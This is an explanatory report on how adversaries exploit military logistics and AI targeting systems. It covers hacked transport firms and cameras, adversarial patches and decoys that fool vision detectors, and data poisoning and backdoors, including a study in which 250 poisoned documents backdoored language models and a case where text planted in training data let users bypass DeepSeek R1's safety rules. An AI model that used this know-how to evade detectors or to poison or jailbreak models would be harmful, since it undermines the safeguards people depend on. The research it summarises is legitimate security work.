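Russia's campaign against Western transport companies took place during a war, so stolen schedules had an immediate use. Agencies from 11 countries described the campaign in NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025). After Russian forces failed to reach their goals in 2022 and Western aid began to arrive, Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence expanded its hacking of the companies delivering the aid. The unit targeted dozens of air, sea and rail transport organisations in 13 countries, and used its victims' business ties to find further targets.

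Once inside, the hackers looked for the staff who coordinated transport and for accounts with access to train schedules and shipping manifests. Those accounts contained the sender, recipient, contents, point of departure, route and destination of aid shipments, along with the train, plane or ship number and the container numbers. The hackers also returned periodically to copy new emails, which kept their information current.

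A manifest records only a company's plans for a shipment, so the unit "likely" used private cameras near border crossings, railway stations and military bases, along with public traffic cameras, to track the deliveries themselves. In the agencies' sample of more than 10,000 cameras that the unit tried to access, 81 percent of the attempts were in Ukraine, about 10 percent in Romania and 4 percent in Poland. An analyst with both sources could learn from a manifest that a train was due and watch for it at the border. The agencies did not name any shipment that Russia attacked as a result.

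The Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, gave firmer evidence of a link in July 2026. Their report, *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (2026), says that at least one Russian service was using image-recognition software to search the feeds of hacked cameras for military vehicles and their loads. According to the services, Russia used the information inside Ukraine in attempts to kill soldiers and destroy equipment, but they had seen no such use outside Ukraine. The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks* adds that a small number of the hacked cameras stood along military supply routes in the Netherlands.

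This is the best evidence that hacking of this type informs attacks, because two intelligence services state it as fact and not as a guess from timing. However, the services published neither their evidence nor an example of a specific strike, and they did not say which Russian service was responsible. Moscow has repeatedly denied hacking Western countries. The link also concerns cameras, so it does not show that anyone used a transport company's stolen files to choose a target. The Dutch, French, German and Finnish governments summoned Russia's ambassadors over espionage and sabotage more broadly, according to NL Times' *Netherlands summons Russian ambassador over Russia's hacking of military supply routes* (2026).

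Russian interest in the supply routes has continued. In November 2026 the security company ESET described a previously unknown Russia-aligned group, which it calls Gorbag. ESET said the group had targeted Ukrainian organisations since at least February 2025, including infrastructure for moving foreign military aid. The group steals what it can quickly and then removes its traces, according to *Russia-linked cyber spies target Ukraine's war crimes investigations, military aid routes* (Antoniuk, 2026).

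### Ship tracking, street cameras and missiles

In November 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published two cases in which it said Iranian hacking had supported missile attacks. AWS can observe hackers' servers and connections across much of the internet, so it could date the intrusions precisely. Its argument that the intrusions led to the attacks is based mostly on those dates.

AWS's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings* describes a group called Imperial Kitten, which AWS suspects of working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group broke into a ship's tracking system in December 2021 and into cameras aboard a vessel in August 2022. On 27 January 2024 it searched for the location of a merchant ship in the Red Sea. On 1 February the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired missiles at that ship and missed. AWS called the correlation between the search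 and the attack "unmistakable".

AWS did not name the ship, but the date matches an attack recorded by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. CENTCOM said that two missiles "likely" aimed at the container ship Koi had fallen into the sea. A day earlier, the Houthis had publicly claimed to have hit the Koi, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi attacks continue unabated despite multiple U.S. strikes*. CMA CGM, which had chartered the Koi, denied this and said the ship had diverted to Djibouti for a medical evacuation. The Houthis were therefore already interested in the ship, however they had found it.

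There are other reasons to doubt that the search contributed to the attack. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and commercial services sell this data, so looking up a ship's location doesn't necessarily require a break-in. A position from 27 January would have been useless for aiming a missile five days later, although it could have helped someone choose the ship or start following it. AWS doesn't show that the hackers passed anything to the Houthis, or say how many other ships the group had looked up that were not attacked. The match is more likely to be a coincidence if there were several hundred than if there were two or three.

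In the other case, a group called MuddyWater, which the US government links to Iran's intelligence ministry, used a server on 17 June 2025 to access live street-camera footage from Jerusalem. Iran fired missiles at the city on 23 June. According to AWS, Israeli authorities reported the same day that Iran was using hacked cameras to adjust its aim. AWS concludes that the timing was no coincidence.

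The Israeli warning came before the barrage. Bloomberg's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025), published on 20 June, quoted Refael Franco, a former cybersecurity official who had spoken on the radio after missiles hit Tel Aviv. Franco said that Iranians were trying to connect to cameras to see where their missiles had landed and improve their precision. The Record noted that he offered no specific evidence. He was describing the use of cameras to check the result of one attack and correct the next, rather than to find a target.

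Israel's cyber agency later supported the general claim, saying that Iran had used hacked home cameras to help its missile targeting during the June war (Insurance Journal, 2026). The agency's head, Yossi Karadi, also said that Iran had hacked parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis in order to harm them (The Jerusalem Post, 2025). When war broke out again in 2026, the Israeli security company Check Point saw attempts to hack cameras rise from 28 February in Israel, four Gulf states, Lebanon and Cyprus. *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes this only as "consistent with" Iranian use of cameras to support missile operations. Iran probably did use cameras in this way, but there is no proof that the pictures MuddyWater obtained on 17 June affected the barrage six days later.

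### Adding up weak signs

Most information about supplies is harmless on its own. Aggregation means combining such pieces until they reveal a secret. Suppose an enemy planner thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a neighbouring power will launch an operation this week. The planner's spies then find that a fuel company has hired extra tankers, a manufacturer has received a rush order for aircraft parts, and a medical supplier is sending field-hospital equipment to a port.

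None of these signs proves that an operation is coming, since companies hire tankers for many reasons. The strength of each sign depends on how much more often it appears when an operation is coming than when none is. Suppose the fuel contract is 4 times more likely, the parts order 5 times and the hospital equipment 3 times. The easiest way to combine them is to turn the starting chance into odds and multiply by each of these numbers. A 5 percent chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

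odds after the signs = (1 / 19) × 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 / 19

chance of an operation = 60 / (60 + 19) ≈ 76%

Alone, the fuel contract would have raised the chance to only 17 percent, the parts order to 21 percent and the hospital equipment to 14 percent. A company that judged each document separately would reasonably have decided that none needed much protection, but together they make an unlikely event probable. An AI service's usage records could provide a fourth sign.

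The multiplication is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that each is just as informative after the planner has seen the others. Supplies rarely meet that condition, because a large exercise also needs fuel, parts and a field hospital, so a planner who has seen the fuel contract should already half expect the other two. Suppose the parts order is then only twice as likely if an operation is coming as if it is not, and the hospital equipment only 1.25 times as likely. The combined factor falls to 4 × 2 × 1.25 = 10, and the chance becomes 10 / (10 + 19), or about 34 percent. The documents are the same in both calculations, but the planner would probably put forces on alert at the higher figure and keep watching at the lower. Signs also overlap when three spies report the same rumour, or when three companies repeat a date from the same email.

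Two other mistakes can also lead a planner to overestimate the chance of an operation. One is forgetting how rare operations are. If the starting chance is 1 percent instead of 5, signs that multiply the odds by 60 raise it to only 38 percent, not 76. The other is counting the signs that appeared and ignoring those that did not. Suppose the airlines have scheduled no extra military flights, and this is only a third as likely when an operation is coming as when none is. The factor of 60 then falls to 20, and a starting chance of 5 percent rises to 51 percent instead of 76.

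The multipliers are guesses unless someone has watched the other side for a long time. Marine Corps Base Hawaii's *OPSEC is important in both war and peace* illustrates this with American football. Miami's defenders knew from recordings of earlier games that a Maryland quarterback had a habit of licking his fingers before he threw a pass. Years of stolen shipping records could similarly show a planner what the other side's supply system looks like in an ordinary month and what changed before its previous operations. Old records therefore have some value even after every shipment in them has arrived.

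### Noise and decoys

One can reasonably argue that all this matters less than it seems. Companies leak information constantly, and a collector with thousands of files may learn no more than one with ten. If hackers got into all 10,000 cameras in the sample of Russian attempts, they would have 240,000 hours of video a day. Watching it all would take 30,000 people on eight-hour shifts, and most of the video would show ordinary traffic.

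Armed forces can also hide a change in activity. FAS's *Operations Security Measures* advises carrying out support work in a way that doesn't reveal more intense preparation, for example by keeping stocks high all year. Forces can alter a leaked plan, too. When reporters asked whether other countries were passing intelligence to Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that "ultimately we move things around" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*, 2026).

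The more active defence is to send false signals. Before the battle of El Alamein in October 1942, the British laid a dummy water pipeline towards the southern end of the front, at a pace that suggested they would finish in November. The attack came earlier and further north. A modern equivalent would be a decoy order for fuel or parts, placed where a spy is likely to read it.

Decoys can work even against an enemy who knows about them. Suppose a military signs extra fuel contracts before 80 percent of operations and in 20 percent of ordinary weeks, so the contracts are four times as likely before an operation. If it then places decoy contracts in half of the remaining ordinary weeks, contracts appear in 60 percent of ordinary weeks and are only 1.3 times as likely before an operation. The enemy can still read every contract but can learn little from them about whether an operation is coming.

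Placing false fuel orders to mislead spies has considerable drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the fuel or deceive a supplier with an order that will never be filled, and deceived suppliers may respond slowly to a real emergency. False orders also end up in the military's own forecasting software unless somebody removes them, and a separate list of the false orders would be valuable to any spy.

AI makes it harder to hide military movements among large amounts of irrelevant data. The image-recognition software that Dutch intelligence described picks out the moments when a military vehicle appears, so people don't have to watch the rest. Chinese companies sell a similar service using satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. One of them, Jing'an Technology, claims to have followed more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements in a few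 days before the war with Iran. Another, MizarVision, labels aircraft and missile batteries in satellite images. According to American defence intelligence cited in Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026), Iran used MizarVision's images to refine attacks on US bases and could identify equipment in minutes instead of hours.

Other evidence for that claim is weaker. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that US officials and experts disagreed about whether America's adversaries were using such products, and MizarVision doesn't publish its client list. According to To Vima, the Pentagon has said that Chinese satellite companies took part in business exchanges with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it gave no details.

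The effect on decoys is harder to judge. Software that compares fuel contracts with tanker movements and satellite pictures can reveal that an order was never delivered, so a convincing decoy now has to appear in several kinds of data. But physical fakes still fool sensors. Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted silhouettes of its bombers on runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. AI also makes false images and documents easy to produce. A program that gathers a hundred posts may count them as separate evidence when they all derive from one satellite picture, which is the overlap error on a much larger scale.

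Even an accurate count of ships and aircraft does not show whether political leaders will decide to use them. MizarVision says it tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but analysts say the operation still caught Beijing by surprise.

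## How knowledge of a targeting system helps an enemy defeat it

Stolen shipping records can warn an enemy that an attack is coming. Once the attack begins, the enemy has to keep its launchers and vehicles off the attacker's target list. If software drafts that list, knowing what the software responds to helps the enemy do this.

### From an image to a decision

A target-recognition model receives an image as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. Its first layers respond to small patterns such as edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The model then scores how likely each part of the image is to contain, for example, a vehicle. The software reports every part that scores above a threshold, often 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst who works from these reports may never look at the rest of the image.

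The system does not report a launcher that scores even slightly below the threshold. An enemy can therefore hide a launcher by lowering its score just enough, even if a person would spot it immediately in the same image. An input altered to make a model misclassify it is called an adversarial example.

A made-up model with three features shows the arithmetic. Suppose it measures how many straight edges an object has (a), how closely the object matches the ground around it (b) and how warm it is (c), then combines them:

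score = 2a − b + 0.5c

The numbers 2, −1 and 0.5 are the model's weights. It reports a target whenever the score is above 0. A launcher with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1 scores 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. Suppose paint, nets and covers can move each feature up or down by at most 0.6. Someone who knows the weights lowers a to 0.4, raises b to 1.1 and lowers c to 0.4:

score = (2 × 0.4) − 1.1 + (0.5 × 0.4) = −0.1

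The software no longer reports the launcher. Someone who doesn't know the weights has to guess whether to raise or lower each feature, and only this one of the eight combinations works. The next best gets a and b right but raises c, which leaves the score at 0.5. Common sense would help here, because anyone would think of covering a warm engine, but most features inside a real model have no such obvious meaning.

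The general rule for the most an attacker can change the score is

largest shift = size of change × sum of the absolute weights

where "absolute" means ignoring the minus signs. Here it gives 0.6 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 2.1, just enough to cancel a score of 2.0.

The rule also explains why changes too small for a person to notice can fool a model. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every input by 0.02 in the right direction shifts the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is only about 0.06. Knowing the right directions therefore makes the shift about 30 times as large, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs. Real models are more complicated, but most respond to small changes in an image roughly as this simple sum does.

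### What each piece of knowledge is worth

An enemy without the weights can still learn a lot if it can see the model's answers. In the example, four readings are enough to recover all three weights: one of the launcher as it is, and one after changing each feature in turn. If lowering a by 0.6 lowers the score by 1.2, the weight on a must be 2. A real model has far too many weights for this, so an attacker would use the answers to train a stand-in model that imitates the target, then test ideas on it in private. According to Scott Pleasants's article in Small Wars Journal, surprisingly few questions are enough to copy many kinds of model this way.

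In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2022 report from the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much different kinds of knowledge about a model help an attacker. They trained a small model to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, such as cars, ships and dogs. They then attacked it by slightly altering every pixel, and varied how much they assumed the attacker knew about the model. An attacker without the weights had to build a substitute model and use it to design the alterations.

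| What the attacker had | Pictures the model still got right |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Nothing, so a stand-in with its own data and design | 18% |
| The model's design (how its layers are arranged) | 15% |
| The training data | 16% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The weights | 8% |

The attack that used the model's weights was the most effective, but an attacker with no inside knowledge did most of the same damage. The test probably understates the value of theft from a military supplier. The attacker's pictures came from the same public collection as the defender's, so the stand-in model was bound to resemble the target. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training pictures to make them less like the defender's, the attack became slightly weaker. They advised the Pentagon to protect its models' weights and training data first, and to repeat the test on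 models it uses.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, used a more realistic set-up, with a camera looking down on a side street and a widely used detector called YOLOv3. They digitally placed a patterned patch on the roofs of cars. One version of the detector was trained to find cars using general aerial pictures. The researchers retrained it on 780 pictures of the street to make a second version, and its average confidence that a car was present rose to 0.96.

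A patch designed on the first version cut the second version's confidence to 0.36, and a patch designed on the second version itself cut it to 0.14. Since the usual detection threshold is 0.5, both patches would have hidden the average car, while a patch with a random pattern would not. An enemy could therefore design an effective patch without the exact weights if it had the model from which the deployed one was made. It would have that model whenever a contractor adapted an open-weight one.

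### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attack "transfers" if it fools a model other than the one it was designed on. The toy example suggests why this happens. A stand-in with the weights 1.5, −0.8 and 0.9 would have every number wrong, but an attacker using it would still know to lower a, raise b and lower c, which is all the attack requires. If the stand-in had the wrong direction for c, the attack would leave the launcher's score at 0.5, but it would still succeed if the attacker could move each feature by 0.8 instead of 0.6. Models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to share many of these directions.

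How well camouflage designed against one detector works on others varies a great deal. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage that researchers designed on two detectors, which reduced the accuracy of other detectors by at least 47 percent. But when Wang and colleagues tried a patch made for YOLOv3 on a much smaller and newer detector that they had retrained on the same street, the detector's confidence only fell from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the detection threshold.

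Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested a roof decal on computer-generated aerial views. They designed it with full access to two models and tried it on several others, including models that mark which pixels belong to a vehicle. The decal succeeded in about 15 percent of cases against the pixel-marking model they had designed it on, 2 percent against a larger version of that model, and 21 percent against one unrelated model.

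An attacker who has only a stand-in for the targeting model would find it hard to predict how the two differ, and might not discover the differences until a missile attack. Stealing the real model's weights removes much of that uncertainty because the attacker can test a disguise on the model itself.

### Printed patches on real vehicles

Outdoors, an attacker has to print the pattern, attach it to a vehicle and rely on the camera to record enough of it. Wang and colleagues printed the patch from their first detector and fixed it to car roofs. That detector's confidence dropped from 0.83 to 0.01, and the retrained version's dropped from 0.96 to 0.38. The attack worked about as well as in the digital test, but they had designed it for that camera and street.

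Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that digital tests can favour the wrong design. In those tests, strips placed around a car lowered the detector's score by 86 percent, against 73 percent for a patch on the roof. But the roof patch usually worked better in the outdoor results they report from Du and colleagues (2022). Woo and Lee suggest that this is because the roof patch moves with the car, whereas a small error in placing the strips can spoil their effect.

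Height is a bigger obstacle. At a resolution of about 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre decal is only 36 pixels wide, and its finer details disappear. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal's success rate against one model fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. It also fell from 29 percent, when the camera looked almost straight down, to zero at angles of more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

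Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem when a drone filmed a Jeep driving through high desert. They knew everything about the three detectors they were attacking, and their patches cut detection almost to zero in digital tests. At 100 feet, the printed patches made the detectors register one Jeep as two objects, but they had no effect much above that height. Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from distant aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field.

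They also argued that even a patch that worked on 99 percent of video frames would fail often enough to let software track a vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the software would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that each frame is independent, but successive frames look much alike, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer than the calculation suggests.

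Results on scale models conflict. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes camouflage that researchers designed using several AI models at once and applied to a 1:18 model car. It succeeded in 66 to 73 percent of tests, depending on the type of detector, a lower rate than in simulation.

Shrestha and colleagues put their printed decal on two die-cast vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs, with and without it, from distances that represented the heights in their simulation. The decal never fooled the detector. Twenty-one failures are too few to show that it doesn't work, since a decal that succeeded 13.3 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of failing all 21 times, and the success rate in simulation was only 12.1 percent.

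They also found that, against ordinary detectors, between half and nine-tenths of the decal's apparent success came from having any object of that size on the roof. This casts doubt on some earlier claims, because a study that doesn't compare the patterned decal with a plain one may credit the pattern with an effect that both would have.

Another of their experiments suggests that details of how a drone is used are worth stealing, as well as its model. They designed a separate decal for each of 24 pictures, and every decal worked on its own picture. A single decal designed for all vehicles, heights and positions worked on only 42 percent of the same pictures. An enemy who knew a particular drone's usual height and camera angle could design for fewer situations and might succeed more often. That information is in flight plans and camera specifications, which a contractor may hold even if it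 has never seen the model's weights.

### Decoys, jamming and bad weather

Someone who knows a system's weakness can often exploit it with less effort. Zhang and colleagues tested software that correctly identified speakers from recordings 82 percent of the time. A sophisticated attack based on knowledge of a model's weights lowered this to 70 percent. Adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and cutting the recording's sampling rate by a tenth, which a listener would not notice, lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software, but the cruder methods required far less knowledge.

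In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. An air force can try this kind of camouflage without a stolen model, but with one it could test whether the camouflage worked.

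A decoy builder does the reverse calculation, to raise the score. In the toy example, a plywood shape that scores −1.0 can reach 1.1 if its builder moves each feature by 0.6 in the right direction. The weights also show which details are worth paying for. Heat has the smallest weight, so the builder could leave out the heater and spend the money on straight edges. The inflatable and wooden tanks in Ukraine have to fool people and several different systems, so their builders can't leave out details in this way.

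An enemy can sometimes evade a detector just by choosing the right moment. When Wang and colleagues added artificial rain, snow, fog and changes of light to their test pictures, their original detector's confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.63 without any patch. One model that Zhang and colleagues used in the desert was trained on satellite pictures of built-up areas, and it often mistook the Jeep for a building. A commander with a supplier's test results could move vehicles in the conditions that produce the most errors. There is no well-documented public case of an army doing this with stolen results.

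Jamming depends more on knowing which signals a weapon uses. The American Excalibur artillery shell uses GPS to help find its target. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress that about 70 percent of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine began to fire them, but only 6 percent did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Excalibur doesn't use AI to recognise targets, but the case shows how quickly an army can adapt after a weapon enters service.

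### Captured drones

Both sides in Ukraine recover each other's drones and take them apart. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the parts in a Russian drone called the V2U, which it said could use AI to search for and select targets. Its computer was built around an Nvidia module.

A drone that has to recognise targets after jamming has cut its radio link must carry the model on board. An enemy that captures the drone intact may be able to copy the model's weights as well as identify the drone's parts, unless its makers have encrypted the weights well or arranged for the drone to erase them. Copying the weights would give the enemy the same advantage as breaking into the manufacturer, without needing a spy.

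A captured drone contains only the software version in use that day, and only a model small enough to run on its computer. It would reveal little about the larger models that analysts use on secure servers, such as those in Maven. Break-ins at suppliers could also reveal the next version of the software before it reaches the front.

### From reading a model to altering it

In all these cases, the enemy studies the system and then changes its own vehicles, signals or timing. An intruder who can edit a developer's files as well as read them may be able to change the system itself. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a failure of confidentiality, in which outsiders see information, from a failure of integrity, in which they change it without permission. They think governments and companies have paid much less attention to integrity.

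Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. An attacker might make the model worse overall, which its owner would probably notice in tests. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular signal, or trigger, appears. The model learns from the poisoned data to connect that trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. Banerjee and Aarne raise the possibility of autonomous weapons that will not attack anything bearing a certain visual mark. Some weapons already have this feature by design, such as the Russian drones with an exempt list described above. A backdoor would in effect add an entry to that list without the owner's knowledge.

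An intruder may be able to poison an AI model without permission to change any of the company's files. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in which Chinese spies steal the passwords of several engineers at an American AI company in 2028. The spies study the filters that the company uses to remove bad training data, then fill public code repositories with material that the filters will miss. The company collects this material and trains its model on it. The resulting model writes software with subtle security flaws, but only when it detects that it is working on American code. The most plausible part of this scenario is that knowledge gained by reading a company's files can help someone outside the company alter its product.

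In a real but much smaller case in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety rules.

Military vision models learn from smaller and more closely controlled datasets than chatbots do. An enemy could also tamper with the training pictures through the suppliers who collect and label them, as Pleasants points out in Small Wars Journal, but there is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned a targeting system's training data.

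A hacker who is already inside a military network has simpler options than a mathematical attack on the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) points out that ordinary hacking of the parts around a model is often more practical. For example, the intruder could delete images before they reach the model. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, therefore treats strong conventional cyber defence as the first protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

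### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments on poisoning large language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

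The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each collection of training text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, then contained a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, repeating every configuration three times.

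One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to install the backdoor. With 250, it worked on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave finished models further training with a backdoor that made them obey harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the amount of clean data a hundredfold.

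The result doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a targeting system. The models tested produced text, and the largest was much smaller than today's leading commercial models. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues say that more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action in one specific situation, may need more examples. They put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not have to get past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. But the study does undermine the belief that the size of a training collection protects a model.

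### How well the defences work

Defenders can retrain their models to counter such attacks. Zhang and colleagues simulated putting a small metal reflector, which shows up as a bright spot on radar images, on each vehicle. Their detector's accuracy score fell from 57 to 32, then rose to 56 after they retrained it on images with reflectors. They note that a defender who discovers such an attack can often send out a corrected model within hours, and they compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which each side gained by reacting faster than the other.

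The defender has to notice the attack before responding to it, and a successful disguise goes unnoticed. Ordinary retraining may also preserve the weakness, as it did in the side street, where the retrained detector still missed cars with a patch made for its predecessor. Wang and colleagues got better results by blacking out the background during training and pasting random patterns onto the cars. Their detector's average confidence was still 0.75 with the printed patch. When they attacked it digitally with full knowledge of the defence, its confidence fell to 0.62, and in their strongest variation to 0.48, just below the threshold.

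If someone steals the weights, the owner can also switch to a spare model. Zhang and colleagues tried this by dividing their training data among three models, so that two would remain secret if a thief got the third. But each model learned from less data, and against an attacker with no inside knowledge, these models got 10 to 12 percent of the pictures right, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend spares only when a theft of the weights is very likely.

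Combining sensors makes deception harder, since a printed pattern that confuses a camera does not affect radar. How much harder depends on how the software combines them. In March 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movements, so it failed to predict the pedestrian's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a military system should keep such records and should not just take a majority vote among its sensors.

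Human review protects better against decoys than against disguises. A person who examines a reported tank may see that it is made of plywood, although checking hundreds of reported tanks takes time, which also helps the enemy. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, people review only what the software reports, so they never see a vehicle that it missed unless somebody also checks a sample of the images in which it found nothing.

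A stolen targeting model would let an enemy run thousands of trials without losses, even before the war started. The enemy could also learn much of this by watching which of its vehicles the other side strikes, but that is slow and ambiguous, because a vehicle may have survived thanks to its netting, a cloud or a shortage of missiles. The enemy may also lose a vehicle and its crew for each lesson. After months of fighting, the same theft would add less to what both sides had already worked out.

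## Spying through people

An enemy can get a supplier's targeting model, or a list of the conditions in which it fails, through the supplier's employees, without breaking into the company's network. Employees have access to such material, carry some of it on laptops and discuss it in meetings. A spy can recruit one of them, get a job at the supplier, or watch and listen from nearby. Recruits and planted colleagues are insiders, people who misuse legitimate access, willingly or under pressure. Watching and listening from nearby requires no insider, and the employees may never learn that it happened.

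### How spies approach employees

Recruiters rarely begin by asking for secrets. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says an approach to an executive may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. The warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business and requests to meet influential colleagues, though honest business contacts do these things too. Invitations to experts are the most common method in the DCSA's figures on cleared contractors, and an expert who receives one often can't tell who is behind it.

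Job offers are even harder to judge. Governments openly recruit engineers for national AI projects, and taking such a job is usually legal, but bringing the old employer's files along is a crime. Prosecutors in both the OpenAI case and the Google case below point to an offer from abroad, which proves nothing by itself.

A state can use relatives to pressure someone who would refuse money. Anthropic found an operation that profiled people with access to Uyghur units in Syria and noted which of them still had family in Xinjiang. Anthropic has since told investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

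Romantic relationships can expose military plans. In 2014, Benjamin Bishop, a former US defence contractor who had worked at Pacific Command in Hawaii, was sentenced to more than seven years in prison after pleading guilty to passing classified information to his Chinese girlfriend and unlawfully keeping classified documents at home. The information he sent her concerned joint training and planning by US and South Korean forces.

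Some spies apply for a job at the company they are targeting. Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such attempts. A successful applicant gets a salary and a company login without having to corrupt anyone, and North Korea has placed workers in Western companies this way. The employer's best chance of stopping a false applicant is during the checks it makes before the first day of work, which an employee whom spies recruit later has already passed.

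### The man outside Palantir's office

The clearest public case of spying on a supplier of targeting software is an allegation not yet tested in court. On 17 November 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, on two counts of working as a foreign agent, one of stalking and one of identity-document fraud. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) describes the target only as a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*, a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the investigation who named the company as Palantir, Maven's software integrator. Palantir did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

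Russia has an obvious reason to be interested in Palantir. The company's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2023 that it was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", according to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*. In May 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said Palantir's technology was supporting strikes deep inside Russia, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees*. D'iu told investigators that the people directing him had said he was working for "the Motherland" against a company that was helping Ukraine fight. His account is good evidence of what they told him, but they might have given a patriotic recruit that reason whatever they really wanted. The reason fits their choice of company.

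Nobody has publicly identified the handlers. An FBI official said that the Russian government had recruited, directed and paid D'iu. The FBI was more cautious in its affidavit, which describes the scheme as having the hallmarks of a Russian intelligence operation, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Russian national accused of spying on employees*.

D'iu came from Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, and had worked in fitness clubs, tattoo parlours and transport. His handlers recruited him through the messaging app Telegram. The FBI says Russian services increasingly use criminals and other "disposable agents" of this kind, whose arrest does them little harm. Couriers brought D'iu three cash payments of $15,000 during the operation, according to *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026).

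Reports differ on when D'iu reached the United States, partly because they describe different stages of the journey. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026) reports that D'iu flew from Istanbul to Mexico City in June and that a smuggler later took him across the border. Reuters and CBS News put the crossing in July. The Justice Department says only that he entered in the summer.

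According to the court documents, D'iu went to two cafés near Palantir's Palo Alto office and photographed the laptop screens of employees working at outdoor tables. He also left a laptop and wireless equipment near the office so his handlers could control them remotely and try to collect data from employees in range. These assignments lasted from a few minutes to three hours.

The handlers sent D'iu "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive. The packages covered the employees' relatives, home addresses, careers and supposed strengths and weaknesses. His tasks included posing as a food-delivery driver to check who lived at an address. Investigators later found a notebook with ten addresses, at least five of them employees' homes.

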